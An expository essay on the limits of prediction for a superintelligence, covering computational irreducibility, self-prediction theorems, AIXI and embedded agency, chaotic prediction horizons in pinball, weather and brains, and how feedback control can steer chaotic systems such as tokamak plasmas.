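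Irreducibility also sets a minimum number of steps, but not how long each one takes. A computer can run Rule 30 much faster than a person with a pencil, and astronomers can simulate a million years of planetary motion in far less than a million years. A computer can therefore still predict the outcome of an irreducible process before it happens, if its steps are fast enough compared with nature's.

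### Answers that do not need every step

Most people who want a prediction do not want every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much leaving out detail helps by trying to coarse-grain all 256 rules of the same type as Rule 30. They divided the row into blocks of cells, replaced each block with a single summary cell, and looked for a simpler rule for updating the summary cells. Running the simpler rule on the summary cells had to give exactly the same result as running the original rule and then summarising.

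Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and gave each block a summary cell, coloured black only if all three cells were black. The summary cells then obey Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. One step of Rule 128 covers three steps of Rule 146. A run of black summary cells loses one cell at each end per step, so a run of 1,000 disappears after 500 steps, or 1,500 steps of Rule 146. Anyone can work this out without running either rule, though the answer leaves out the finer pattern.

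Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110, which can run any program. But their most predictable version of Rule 110 contains almost no information, because it records only whether the sequence 01010 appears in a block, and the rule never produces that sequence after the first row. They found no coarse-grained version of the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, and did not know whether none was possible or they lacked the computing power to find one. Coarse-graining can thus make an irreducible process predictable, but the predictable part may not be of interest.

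In protein structure prediction, the predictable part has proved valuable. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A simulation that follows the atoms advances by about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. AlphaFold 2, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the final shape without simulating the folding.

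The shortcut relies on two large stores of data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades. The system also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably lie close to each other in the folded shape, because natural selection has kept the combinations that fit.

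In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted structures. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In 2025 the developers of Boltz-2, an open model, reported that it could estimate how strongly a drug binds to a protein almost as accurately as detailed physical simulations, and about a thousand times faster. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug design, claimed that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on hard cases unlike the training data, but it has not published how the system works.

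These systems leave out much of what a full simulation would show. AlphaFold normally gives one still shape, and does not show how the protein reached it, how long that took or how it moves afterwards. Some proteins have no fixed shape. The systems can also fail on cases unlike their training data. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill reported in 2025 that when they altered a protein so that a molecule should no longer bind to it, AlphaFold 3 and similar systems often still placed the molecule in its old position.

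Wolfram suspects that neural networks do well on proteins partly because people judge success by whether the general shape looks right, much as they judge whether a picture shows a cat. This underrates the results, since the 2020 test measured distances between atoms and did not depend on anyone's impression. He also suggests, more plausibly, that the networks mostly match pieces of a protein to pieces in the training data, but have also found regularities that scientists did not know about.

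The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues against the Singularity that no increase in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) agrees, but replies that a system doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This reply succeeds, because people can't solve undecidable problems in general either, and superintelligence only requires doing much better than people. Yampolskiy is less convincing when he adds that quantum computers would avoid most limits of complexity. They speed up some calculations enormously, but nobody has shown that they could quickly solve the hardest scheduling or routing problems. For those, a superintelligence would probably have to accept good approximate answers, as airlines and delivery companies already do.

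### Why a part cannot hold a copy of the whole

A machine that predicts the world is also part of it, so it cannot store a full, uncompressed copy of the world, however fast its hardware is. Suppose the machine's memory holds *M* bits and the rest of the world holds *R* bits. The copy needs *M* + *R* bits, but the machine has only *M*, so the copy fits only if *R* is zero, meaning that nothing exists except the machine's memory.

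Compression helps if the world is regular enough. One description of a crystal's pattern, with a note that it repeats a billion times, can replace a billion descriptions. But compression cannot work for every possible world, because a memory of *M* bits has 2^*M* states and the world has 2^(*M*+*R*). At least two worlds must therefore share a description, and the machine's memory cannot distinguish between them.

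The difficulty is a shortage of space, not self-reference. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text. The program contains a coded version of its instructions and uses it twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. A machine can therefore store a complete description of its own program, but it doesn't have room for an uncompressed record of its entire memory along with everything else.

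### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A machine with enough memory could still fail if its forecast affects the event. For example, a computer might have to predict whether a lamp will be on or off at noon by displaying "on" or "off" on its screen, when an engineer has wired the lamp to do the opposite of what the screen shows. If the computer has a description of the wiring and unlimited time, it can work out in advance how the lamp would respond to each forecast, but whichever one it displays will be false.

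A forecast can influence events and still be correct. Suppose a screen forecasts the temperature of a room, and a heater turns itself down as the forecast rises, so that the temperature will be 30 degrees minus half the forecast. A forecast of 20 degrees will then be correct, because 30 − 10 = 20. The forecaster only has to find a number that remains correct after the heater has reacted to it. No correct forecast exists for the lamp, because it always does the opposite of what is forecast.

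Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical physics, no calculating machine could fully predict its own future, because taking in information about itself changes the state it is describing. Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, later considered a person who receives a forecast of their own choice. If believing the forecast would change the person's brain, a forecast that is correct while the observer keeps it secret may become wrong once the person believes it. A revised forecast could allow for the belief, but it would then be correct only if the person believed it. MacKay concluded that there is no forecast of the choice that the person must accept, even if the observer can predict the choice perfectly.

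In 1965 Michael Scriven went further by imagining a person who wants to be unpredictable and has the same information and computing power as the predictor. This person can work out the prediction, even if it is kept secret, and then do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that the argument needs both sides to finish their calculations. Each has to reproduce what the other calculates, so giving one of them enough time may leave the other with too little. A predictor that keeps its forecast secret and has more computing power can therefore predict what Scriven's person will do, but these advantages would not help a computer that has to display its forecast to the lamp.

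### Wolpert's limits on inference

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) turned such cases into a theorem that covers observation and memory as well as prediction. He considers all histories that the laws of physics allow. An "inference device" has a setup, such as the program and data someone gives it, and a yes-or-no conclusion. Because the device is part of the universe, both depend on the universe's history. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, some setup guarantees the right conclusion.

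Wolpert proved that for every device there is a quantity it cannot infer. The simplest example is the opposite of the device's own conclusion. To say correctly whether its conclusion will be "no", the device would have to conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no".

He also describes a version that seems to be about the outside world. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe will display "yes" or "no" at noon. Each possible state of the universe in which it displays "yes" leads, by the laws of physics, to a particular state at one o'clock, and these later states form a set. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside this set at one o'clock. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. Giving the computer more time does not help, and neither does putting the correct answer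 into its program.

The theorem assumes nothing about chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that such limits would apply even to devices that could compute more than any Turing machine or send signals faster than light. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", because no predictor inside the universe can be infallible about everything, even if the universe is deterministic.

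The limit is narrow, though. Wolpert also proved that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it, so a second computer might correctly predict what the first one will display. He adds that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions, not every possible one. The theorem rules out omniscience, but a machine that could predict everything except certain facts tied to its own answers would still be extraordinarily powerful.

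### Whether a universe could simulate itself

Some writers argue that a universe cannot contain an accurate simulation of itself because the simulation would never end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) points out that intelligent beings inside such a simulation would presumably build a simulation too, and so would the beings inside that one. But Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that self-simulation is mathematically possible under certain conditions.

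His proof assumes that a universe's behaviour is computable and that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program. It then uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows that a program can obtain its own description and calculate with it. A program that prints its own text is a simple example. The computer can therefore run a program that works out the future state of its entire universe, including the computer and the program. As the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) explains, universes simulated inside one another do not have to become simpler at each level.

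This is consistent with the argument that a part cannot hold a copy of the whole, because Wolpert assumes that the computer's memory can keep growing while the rest of the universe stays finite. The computer might finish its record of Monday's world on Wednesday, using memory it gained on Tuesday. In a universe with a fixed limit on memory, such as Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits, a complete uncompressed record would not fit. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets his conditions, and he notes that cosmology may prevent it.

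Self-simulation also doesn't let a computer foresee the state of the whole world. Wolpert's definition requires only that the computer eventually produce the right state, even if that is after the event. If the computer finished early, its record would still be in its memory at the time the record describes. An uncompressed record would then have to contain both itself and the rest of the universe, so it would have to be longer than itself.

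### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

The conflict between making ideal predictions about the world and being part of it is clearest in AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter believes this formal theory of intelligence allows rigorous study of many questions about superintelligences, at least in principle.

AIXI receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment and gives a program *q* of length *ℓ*(*q*) bits the weight 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)). A program of 10 bits therefore counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits. AIXI discards the programs that do not reproduce everything it has observed so far. It then compares all possible plans, where a plan specifies what to do after every possible observation, and gives each plan the value

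Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × (total reward from the plan if *q* is the environment),

with the sum running over the programs that remain. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest value, observes the result, and repeats the process.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding the programs that reproduce the observations would require solving the halting problem. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. The time it needs for each action grows roughly as *t* × 2^*l*. With *l* = 400, or about fifty characters of text, a single action would take more operations than Lloyd's 10¹²⁰.

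AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains AIXI. Its hypotheses are all computable programs, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them can describe it exactly. The computable version has a similar problem, because it takes far longer to run than any of the programs it considers. Both versions treat the agent as separate from the environment and exchanging messages with it. If an anvil were about to fall on the computer, none of the hypotheses would represent the impact as stopping the agent's own calculations.

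Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the study of agents without this separation "embedded agency". An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same material, and may have to reason about copies or improved versions of itself. Their work mainly sets out the problems and does not offer a finished replacement for AIXI.

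Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It is meant for an agent that has not had time to work out everything its beliefs imply. For a very distant digit of π, a sensible probability is one in ten for each of the ten possible values. The method works like a market in which programs bet on statements, with prices set so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. A computer could run the method, but far too slowly for practical use.

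In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles, which allow agents to reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. It avoids contradiction by answering at random where necessary. For the contrary lamp, it would answer "on" half the time. The lamp would then also be on half the time, so the probability would be right even though each answer was wrong. No program can fully compute such an oracle, but programs can approach one in the limit.

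Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the other digits open. The agent considers every probability distribution consistent with the hypothesis and chooses the action with the best worst-case result. This lets it use what it knows about the even-numbered digits without modeling the process that produces the others, even if that process is more complex than the agent.

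## How small measurement errors limit prediction

A machine that could work out everything the laws of physics imply would still have to start from measurements, and every measurement contains some error. In many systems the error stays small enough to ignore, but in a chaotic system it grows exponentially and soon makes any detailed forecast unreliable.

### The prediction horizon

Small errors grow quickly under a simple rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part of the result, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Each step doubles any error in the starting number, so an error of one millionth grows to about a half in 19 steps, which makes the forecast useless.

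The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast such errors grow. Suppose two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart and are a distance δ(*t*) apart at time *t*. Then λ is the value that

(1/*t*) · ln(δ(*t*)/δ₀)

approaches over long times, when δ₀ is small enough that the copies stay close together throughout. For the doubling rule, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A positive λ is the usual sign of chaos in a system whose motion stays within bounds.

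While the error is small, it grows roughly as δ₀ · e^(λ*t*). If a forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, the prediction horizon is the time at which δ₀ · e^(λ*t*) equals Δ:

*t* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, every fixed gain in the horizon requires multiplying that precision. If errors double every day, instruments ten times as accurate extend the forecast by 3.3 days, and another 3.3 days requires another tenfold improvement. If errors grew in proportion to time, instruments ten times as accurate would make the forecast last ten times as long. A superintelligence could design better instruments, but, as Heninger and Johnson note, it would get only logarithmic returns from them.

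The formula restricts some forecasts far more than others. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, roughly every five million years, an interval called the Lyapunov time (1/λ). The solar system is therefore chaotic, but astronomers can still forecast the next century's eclipses.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

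In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger calculates the horizon for a ball bouncing between three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm.

Imagine two balls moving towards the same disk along parallel paths, a tiny distance d*b* apart. A ball whose path runs a distance *b* to one side of the disk's centre hits the edge at an angle θ from head-on, where *b* = *R* sin θ. The two balls therefore hit at angles that differ by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ). Since a ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, the balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

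2*L* · dθ = (2*L*/*R*) · d*b*/cos θ.

Cos θ is never more than 1, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R* = 5.

An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the middle of a disk, the other could miss it entirely. In the formula, λ is at least ln 5 per bounce, and predicting each extra bounce requires measuring the starting position at least five times as precisely.

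The calculation assumes a level, frictionless table, perfectly round disks and collisions that don't slow the ball, and it ignores any error in the ball's velocity. Heninger argues that a real table would be even harder to predict. But the calculation also treats the ball as a point, which makes its path seem harder to predict than it is. A standard ball is 2.7 cm across, so its centre travels a shorter distance between bounces and turns as if the disks were larger. The error then grows at least about threefold per bounce, and the prediction horizon is about 17 bounces instead of 12.

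A quantum calculation does not extend the forecast. Quantum mechanics describes a ball whose position and velocity are as definite as possible as a small packet of waves. The packet's centre follows the path that ordinary mechanics predicts, but its width grows as fast as the error in the ordinary calculation. After about a dozen bounces, the packet covers much of the table, and the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

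Quantum mechanics allows the ball's position to be fixed much more precisely than the width of an atom, contrary to Heninger's claim. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle requires only that the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum be at least *ħ*/2. For an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre per second, this allows an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. If the error grows fivefold per bounce, the horizon would be about 22 bounces. That is only ten more than with an error the width of an atom, despite a ten-million-fold gain in precision. In practice, the jiggling of the atoms in the disks would probably set a stricter limit.

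### Three black holes

Gravity can amplify errors far more than a pinball table does. Tjarda Boekholt, Simon Portegies Zwart and Mauri Valtonen (2020) simulated groups of three bodies that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each simulation forwards and then in reverse to see whether the bodies returned to their starting points. In an exact solution they always would, so a failure meant that tiny numerical errors had grown large enough to change the outcome. The share of failures fell as the calculations became more accurate.

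Boekholt and his colleagues then applied this pattern to triples of massive black holes and concluded that up to 5 per cent of them would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length. A Planck length is about 10⁻⁵¹ of a light year, so if the black holes start a light year apart, their motion must multiply errors by roughly 10⁵¹. If no measurement can be finer than the Planck length, nobody could forecast how these triples end. The result applies to triples that have no overall rotation and move under Newton's laws, and most of those need less precision.

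### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made chaos famous with a 1963 model of moving air that had only three variables. In 1969 he argued that real weather is harder to predict than a constant error growth rate λ would suggest, because errors at smaller scales grow faster. An error in a single cloud grows within hours, while an error in a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days to grow.

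This can put an absolute limit on the horizon. Suppose that errors spread from each scale of motion to the scale twice as large, and that each of these steps takes 63 per cent as long as the next larger one, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. If the last step takes five days, the total time is at most

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 13.5 days,

however small the starting error. The five days are only an illustration, but any other figure would also give a finite total. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this absolute limit, rather than for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

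The two-week figure slightly predates Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated it from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They add that Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for measuring the limit.

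Later simulations have given similar figures. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes by up to five days, to about 15. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran a conventional physics-based model with starting errors ranging from today's level down to a thousandth of it. As the errors shrank to a tenth of today's level, the forecast horizon lengthened steadily, as the formula with a constant λ predicts. Below that level, the errors grew faster and faster, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days.

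The exact number depends on how much error a user will tolerate. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations in which errors stop growing only after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. All these figures come from models, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice with one small change.

### Why AI weather models miss the butterfly effect

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they match or beat conventional models on many measures of accuracy. Researchers have therefore asked whether AI models also reproduce the growth of small errors.

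Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the AI model Pangu-Weather from starting conditions that differed very slightly. The differences grew slowly, as if ever better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. Their 2026 study tested six AI models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the errors grew slowly, as in Pangu-Weather. Others showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. In the physics-based model, by contrast, the errors grew first in areas of rain and storms.

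Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, reached a similar conclusion about four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Their evidence is more limited because it comes from one starting date and because, at scales of about 400 km, the forecasts from three of the models already differed too much at the start for rapid growth in those differences to show.

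The likely cause is the training data. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned the average influence of the fast variables but not the rapid error growth that the fast variables cause. Networks trained on all the variables, at the finest time step, reproduced the rapid growth, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large.

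Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear because the hourly version has to run 24 times as often, which lets its own errors accumulate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to estimate past weather from present weather, and its estimates were useful up to 6.5 days back. Physical equations that include friction break down quickly when a computer runs them backwards, so the network must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. Slow error growth in an AI model is therefore poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere itself.

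### Whether a better starting state could beat the limit

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the best available reconstruction of the weather at that time. They compared the forecast with what happened next, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions.

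The adjusted starting states reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim took this as a sign that large weather patterns may be predictable for much longer than two weeks, because small errors may affect them only weakly as they grow.

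However, the method uses the later weather to find the starting state, so it cannot be used to forecast. The adjustments might also have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the record of the weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell most on the fourth day, by 21 per cent, while GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent on the same day.

Newer experiments strengthen this doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when they adjusted the starting state in the same cases. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87 per cent. A close fit therefore does not show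 that the starting state was right, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit to prediction.

The best estimate of the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes is therefore still about two weeks, though this comes from simulations and is not a proven law. Forecasters have not reached that limit yet, so a superintelligence could probably forecast several days further ahead than they do. But if the physics-based models are right, it could not forecast a particular storm two months ahead, however good its instruments.

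### What remains predictable

Chaos makes the details of a system unpredictable in the long run, but its statistics can often still be predicted. For almost every starting number, repeated doubling under the rule gives results below ½ half the time in the long run, even though someone who knows the starting number only approximately can't predict the result after 100 steps. Similarly, in 2019 Nicholas Stone and Nathan Leigh derived the probabilities of the different ways in which a chaotic system of three bodies under gravity can break up, without following the motion of any particular three bodies.

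Averages and slowly changing quantities also stay predictable for longer than details. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting states cancels some of the errors, and Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which these averages kept some skill for about 23 days. Ocean temperatures change slowly enough for forecasters to predict El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead. Anyone can predict that next July in London will be warmer than next January. Skilled pinball players similarly keep the ball in parts of the table where its motion is predictable.

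Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI climate models can also reproduce the statistics of the climate simulations they were trained on. The models may still respond incorrectly when conditions change, as simple trained models with some variables missing have done.

Sometimes a system's statistics are unpredictable too. According to Heninger and Johnson, this can happen when a system has several lasting patterns of behaviour and its starting state determines which one it follows, or when its statistics drift chaotically. In either case, a forecaster cannot simply replace the lost details with a long-run average.

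### Chaos in the brain

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applies these ideas to copying a human mind. It reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, usually with a Lyapunov time of less than a second. It concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within a second.

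The horizon could be somewhat longer, because it depends on the copy's accuracy as well as the Lyapunov time. For a copy accurate to one part in ten billion, ln(Δ/δ₀) is about 23, so the copy could match the original for about 23 Lyapunov times. With a Lyapunov time of less than a second, this is still less than half a minute.

Experiments support part of the argument by showing that small disturbances can spread in a brain. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike (electrical pulse) from a single neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. They concluded that the exact timing of spikes is too unreliable to carry much information, and that the cortex probably relies on average firing rates. Many small disturbances may therefore be unimportant to how the brain works.

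Nobody has shown that brains amplify disturbances all the way from atoms to behaviour. AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers can rarely distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of whole-brain activity. It also argues that chaos is probably useful to brains, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. This is a conjecture, because chaos might instead be a side effect of connections that are useful for other reasons.

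If such amplification occurs, an emulation might have to include much finer detail. AI Impacts collects estimates of 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a brain model based on neurons and their connections, and 10⁴³ for one that follows the random motion of molecules. It also considers it plausible that only a quantum model would be enough, but acknowledges that practically all neuroscientists disagree.

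The argument is strongest against predicting exactly what a particular person will do, and weaker against making a copy with the same memories, abilities and character. Even two perfect copies of a person would diverge if random molecular motion affected them differently, but each might still behave as that person typically does. This is close to Kurzweil's standard for a good enough copy. Chaos would prevent such a copy only if small differences also changed the person's typical behaviour, and AI Impacts makes no strong claim that they do.

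### Details that nobody could copy

In his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson suggested a deeper obstacle. He started from the no-cloning theorem, which shows that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine could copy a particle whose spin points up, and also one whose spin points down. If it were given a particle in an equal combination of up and down, quantum mechanics implies that it would produce a linked pair, which would be either both up or both down when measured. Two true copies would be independent, so they would disagree half the time.

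The theorem is established, but Aaronson's use of it is a conjecture. He proposed that some quantum states, which he called "freebits", have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that nobody could assign probabilities to what they will do. If brains amplified freebits until they influenced decisions, a predictor could not learn their states beforehand without disturbing them. This would limit prediction more than ordinary quantum randomness does, because a machine can still calculate the odds of ordinary quantum events.

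Aaronson presented the idea as speculation, and nobody has found a freebit in a brain. He explained that it would count against the idea if scientists could measure a living brain without damaging it and then reliably calculate the odds of its owner's choices, because freebits would then have no role.

The no-cloning theorem also does not rule out copying ordinary information. If a scanner could measure the strengths of the connections between neurons, a computer could copy the results as easily as it copies a text. If memory and character depend on features like these, copying a person would not require copying any unknown quantum state.

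## Acting on systems that cannot be predicted

Errors in a forecast of a chaotic system grow the further ahead it looks. An agent that can watch the system and act on it can correct errors as they appear, so chaos limits what the agent can do much less than what it can predict.

### The dispute over pinball

Heninger calculated that nobody can predict a pinball for more than about twelve bounces. He argued that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play, however intelligent they are. Professionals still play far better than other people, he explained, because they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers, which keeps it out of the chaotic parts of the table.

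The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that this explanation defeats the conclusion. The calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball, but skill at pinball consists of hitting it at the right moments. The number of bounces also plays no part in Heninger's argument, which would reach the same conclusion from a horizon of 13 bounces or 1,200. Gwern claims that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. That may be an exaggeration, but good players do score highly without long forecasts, which is all Gwern's argument needs. AI Impacts accepts part of the point, noting that a machine could outplay people by reacting faster or by hitting the ball away from the most chaotic areas.

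Gwern also gives a more general counterexample. Suppose one button starts a process that nobody can predict even one step ahead, and a second button gives the largest possible prize. An ideal agent presses the second button and needs no model of the chaotic process. So there is no general rule connecting how unpredictable an environment is with how well an agent can do in it. Heninger's inference does hold when an agent has to commit in advance and cannot avoid the chaos, as when someone bets on which disk an untouched ball will hit on its twentieth bounce.

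### How feedback works

Good pinball players rely on feedback. In a feedback loop, a sensor measures how far a system has strayed from the desired state, a controller works out a correction, and an actuator, such as a motor or a flipper, applies it. The loop repeats before the remaining error has time to grow.

Suppose a cart has to stay at a mark on a track, and its distance from the mark doubles every second. If it starts one millimetre away, it will be about a metre away after ten seconds and a kilometre away after twenty. To predict its position after twenty seconds to within a metre, an observer would have to measure its starting position to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

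Suppose a controller measures the cart's distance from the mark every tenth of a second, to within one millimetre, and moves the cart back by the measured amount. Each correction leaves an error of at most one millimetre, which grows by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, before the next correction. If nothing else disturbs the cart, it stays within about 1.07 millimetres of the mark while the loop runs, even though the controller never predicts more than a tenth of a second ahead.

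The corrections can be incomplete, as long as each one removes more error than has built up since the last, which here is about 7 per cent of the total. A controller that acts every two seconds has to remove more than 75 per cent, because the error quadruples in between. One that acts every ten seconds has to remove more than 99.9 per cent.

In the early 2000s, control theorists including Girish Nair and Robin Evans worked out how much information a feedback loop needs to control an unstable system. If errors double every second, the controller must receive more than one bit per second about the system's state. For a pinball whose errors grow fivefold per bounce, the threshold is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. A forecaster needs the same information but has to collect all of it at the start. Predicting 100 bounces would take about 230 bits, which means measuring the ball's position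 to one part in 10⁷⁰. A controller can use ordinary instruments because it collects only a few bits at a time.

### Steering chaos with small pushes

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a chaotic system with very small pushes. Such a system typically has infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, repeating patterns that it would follow forever if it started exactly on one. Even the smallest error drives it away, but its chaotic motion eventually brings it close to each orbit again. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to a chosen orbit and then apply small corrections that keep it there.

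The doubling rule, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, has an orbit that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a controller can add or subtract up to 0.01 at each step and can measure the number to within 0.001. It works as follows:

1. It waits until the measured number is within 0.005 of 1/3 or 2/3, which takes about a hundred steps on average.
2. It subtracts twice the measured deviation from the next result, which cancels the effect of the doubling.
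3. It repeats this at every step.

After each push, the only remaining deviation comes from measurement error and is at most 0.002, so later pushes never need to exceed 0.006. The controller can keep the number near the orbit indefinitely, even though a forecast based on the same measurements would be useless after about nine steps.

In a physical system, the push is usually a small change in a quantity such as voltage or magnetic field strength. Experimenters can estimate the right size for this change from recordings of the system's past behaviour, without knowing its equations. Later in 1990, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano used the method to steady a metal ribbon that was swaying chaotically in a magnetic field.

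Sensitivity to small changes can even help a controller, because a small push can have a large effect. NASA engineers took advantage of this in the 1980s, when they used a little fuel and a series of passes by the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet.

A controller can predict what a push will do only if its uncertainty about the system's state is smaller than the push. Gwern argues that if a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, a flap at some other point must be able to stop one. That may be true in the equations, but finding the right flap would require knowing the state of the rest of the atmosphere to about the precision of a single flap. Practical weather control would need stronger interventions, such as seeding clouds, and AI Impacts notes that the controllers would have to adjust them daily as errors grew.

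### Holding a plasma in place

Fusion researchers control a turbulent system every time they run a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot gas, called plasma, in a magnetic field. Tokamaks often work better when the plasma's cross-section is taller than it is wide, but this shape makes the plasma unstable, so a slight drift up or down grows until the plasma hits the wall. As the plasma drifts, it induces electric currents in the metal structures around it. These currents push the plasma back, which slows the drift and gives the control system time to react.

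In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a Swiss tokamak by adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network kept the plasma in position and formed it into several shapes. It did this by correcting the plasma's overall position, shape and current, without having to predict the individual swirls of turbulence. In February 2025 operators of the French tokamak WEST maintained a plasma for 1,337 seconds, or more than 22 minutes.

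Control of the plasma still fails at times. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its heat and current, which can damage the machine. Preventing disruptions remains a major problem for fusion research.

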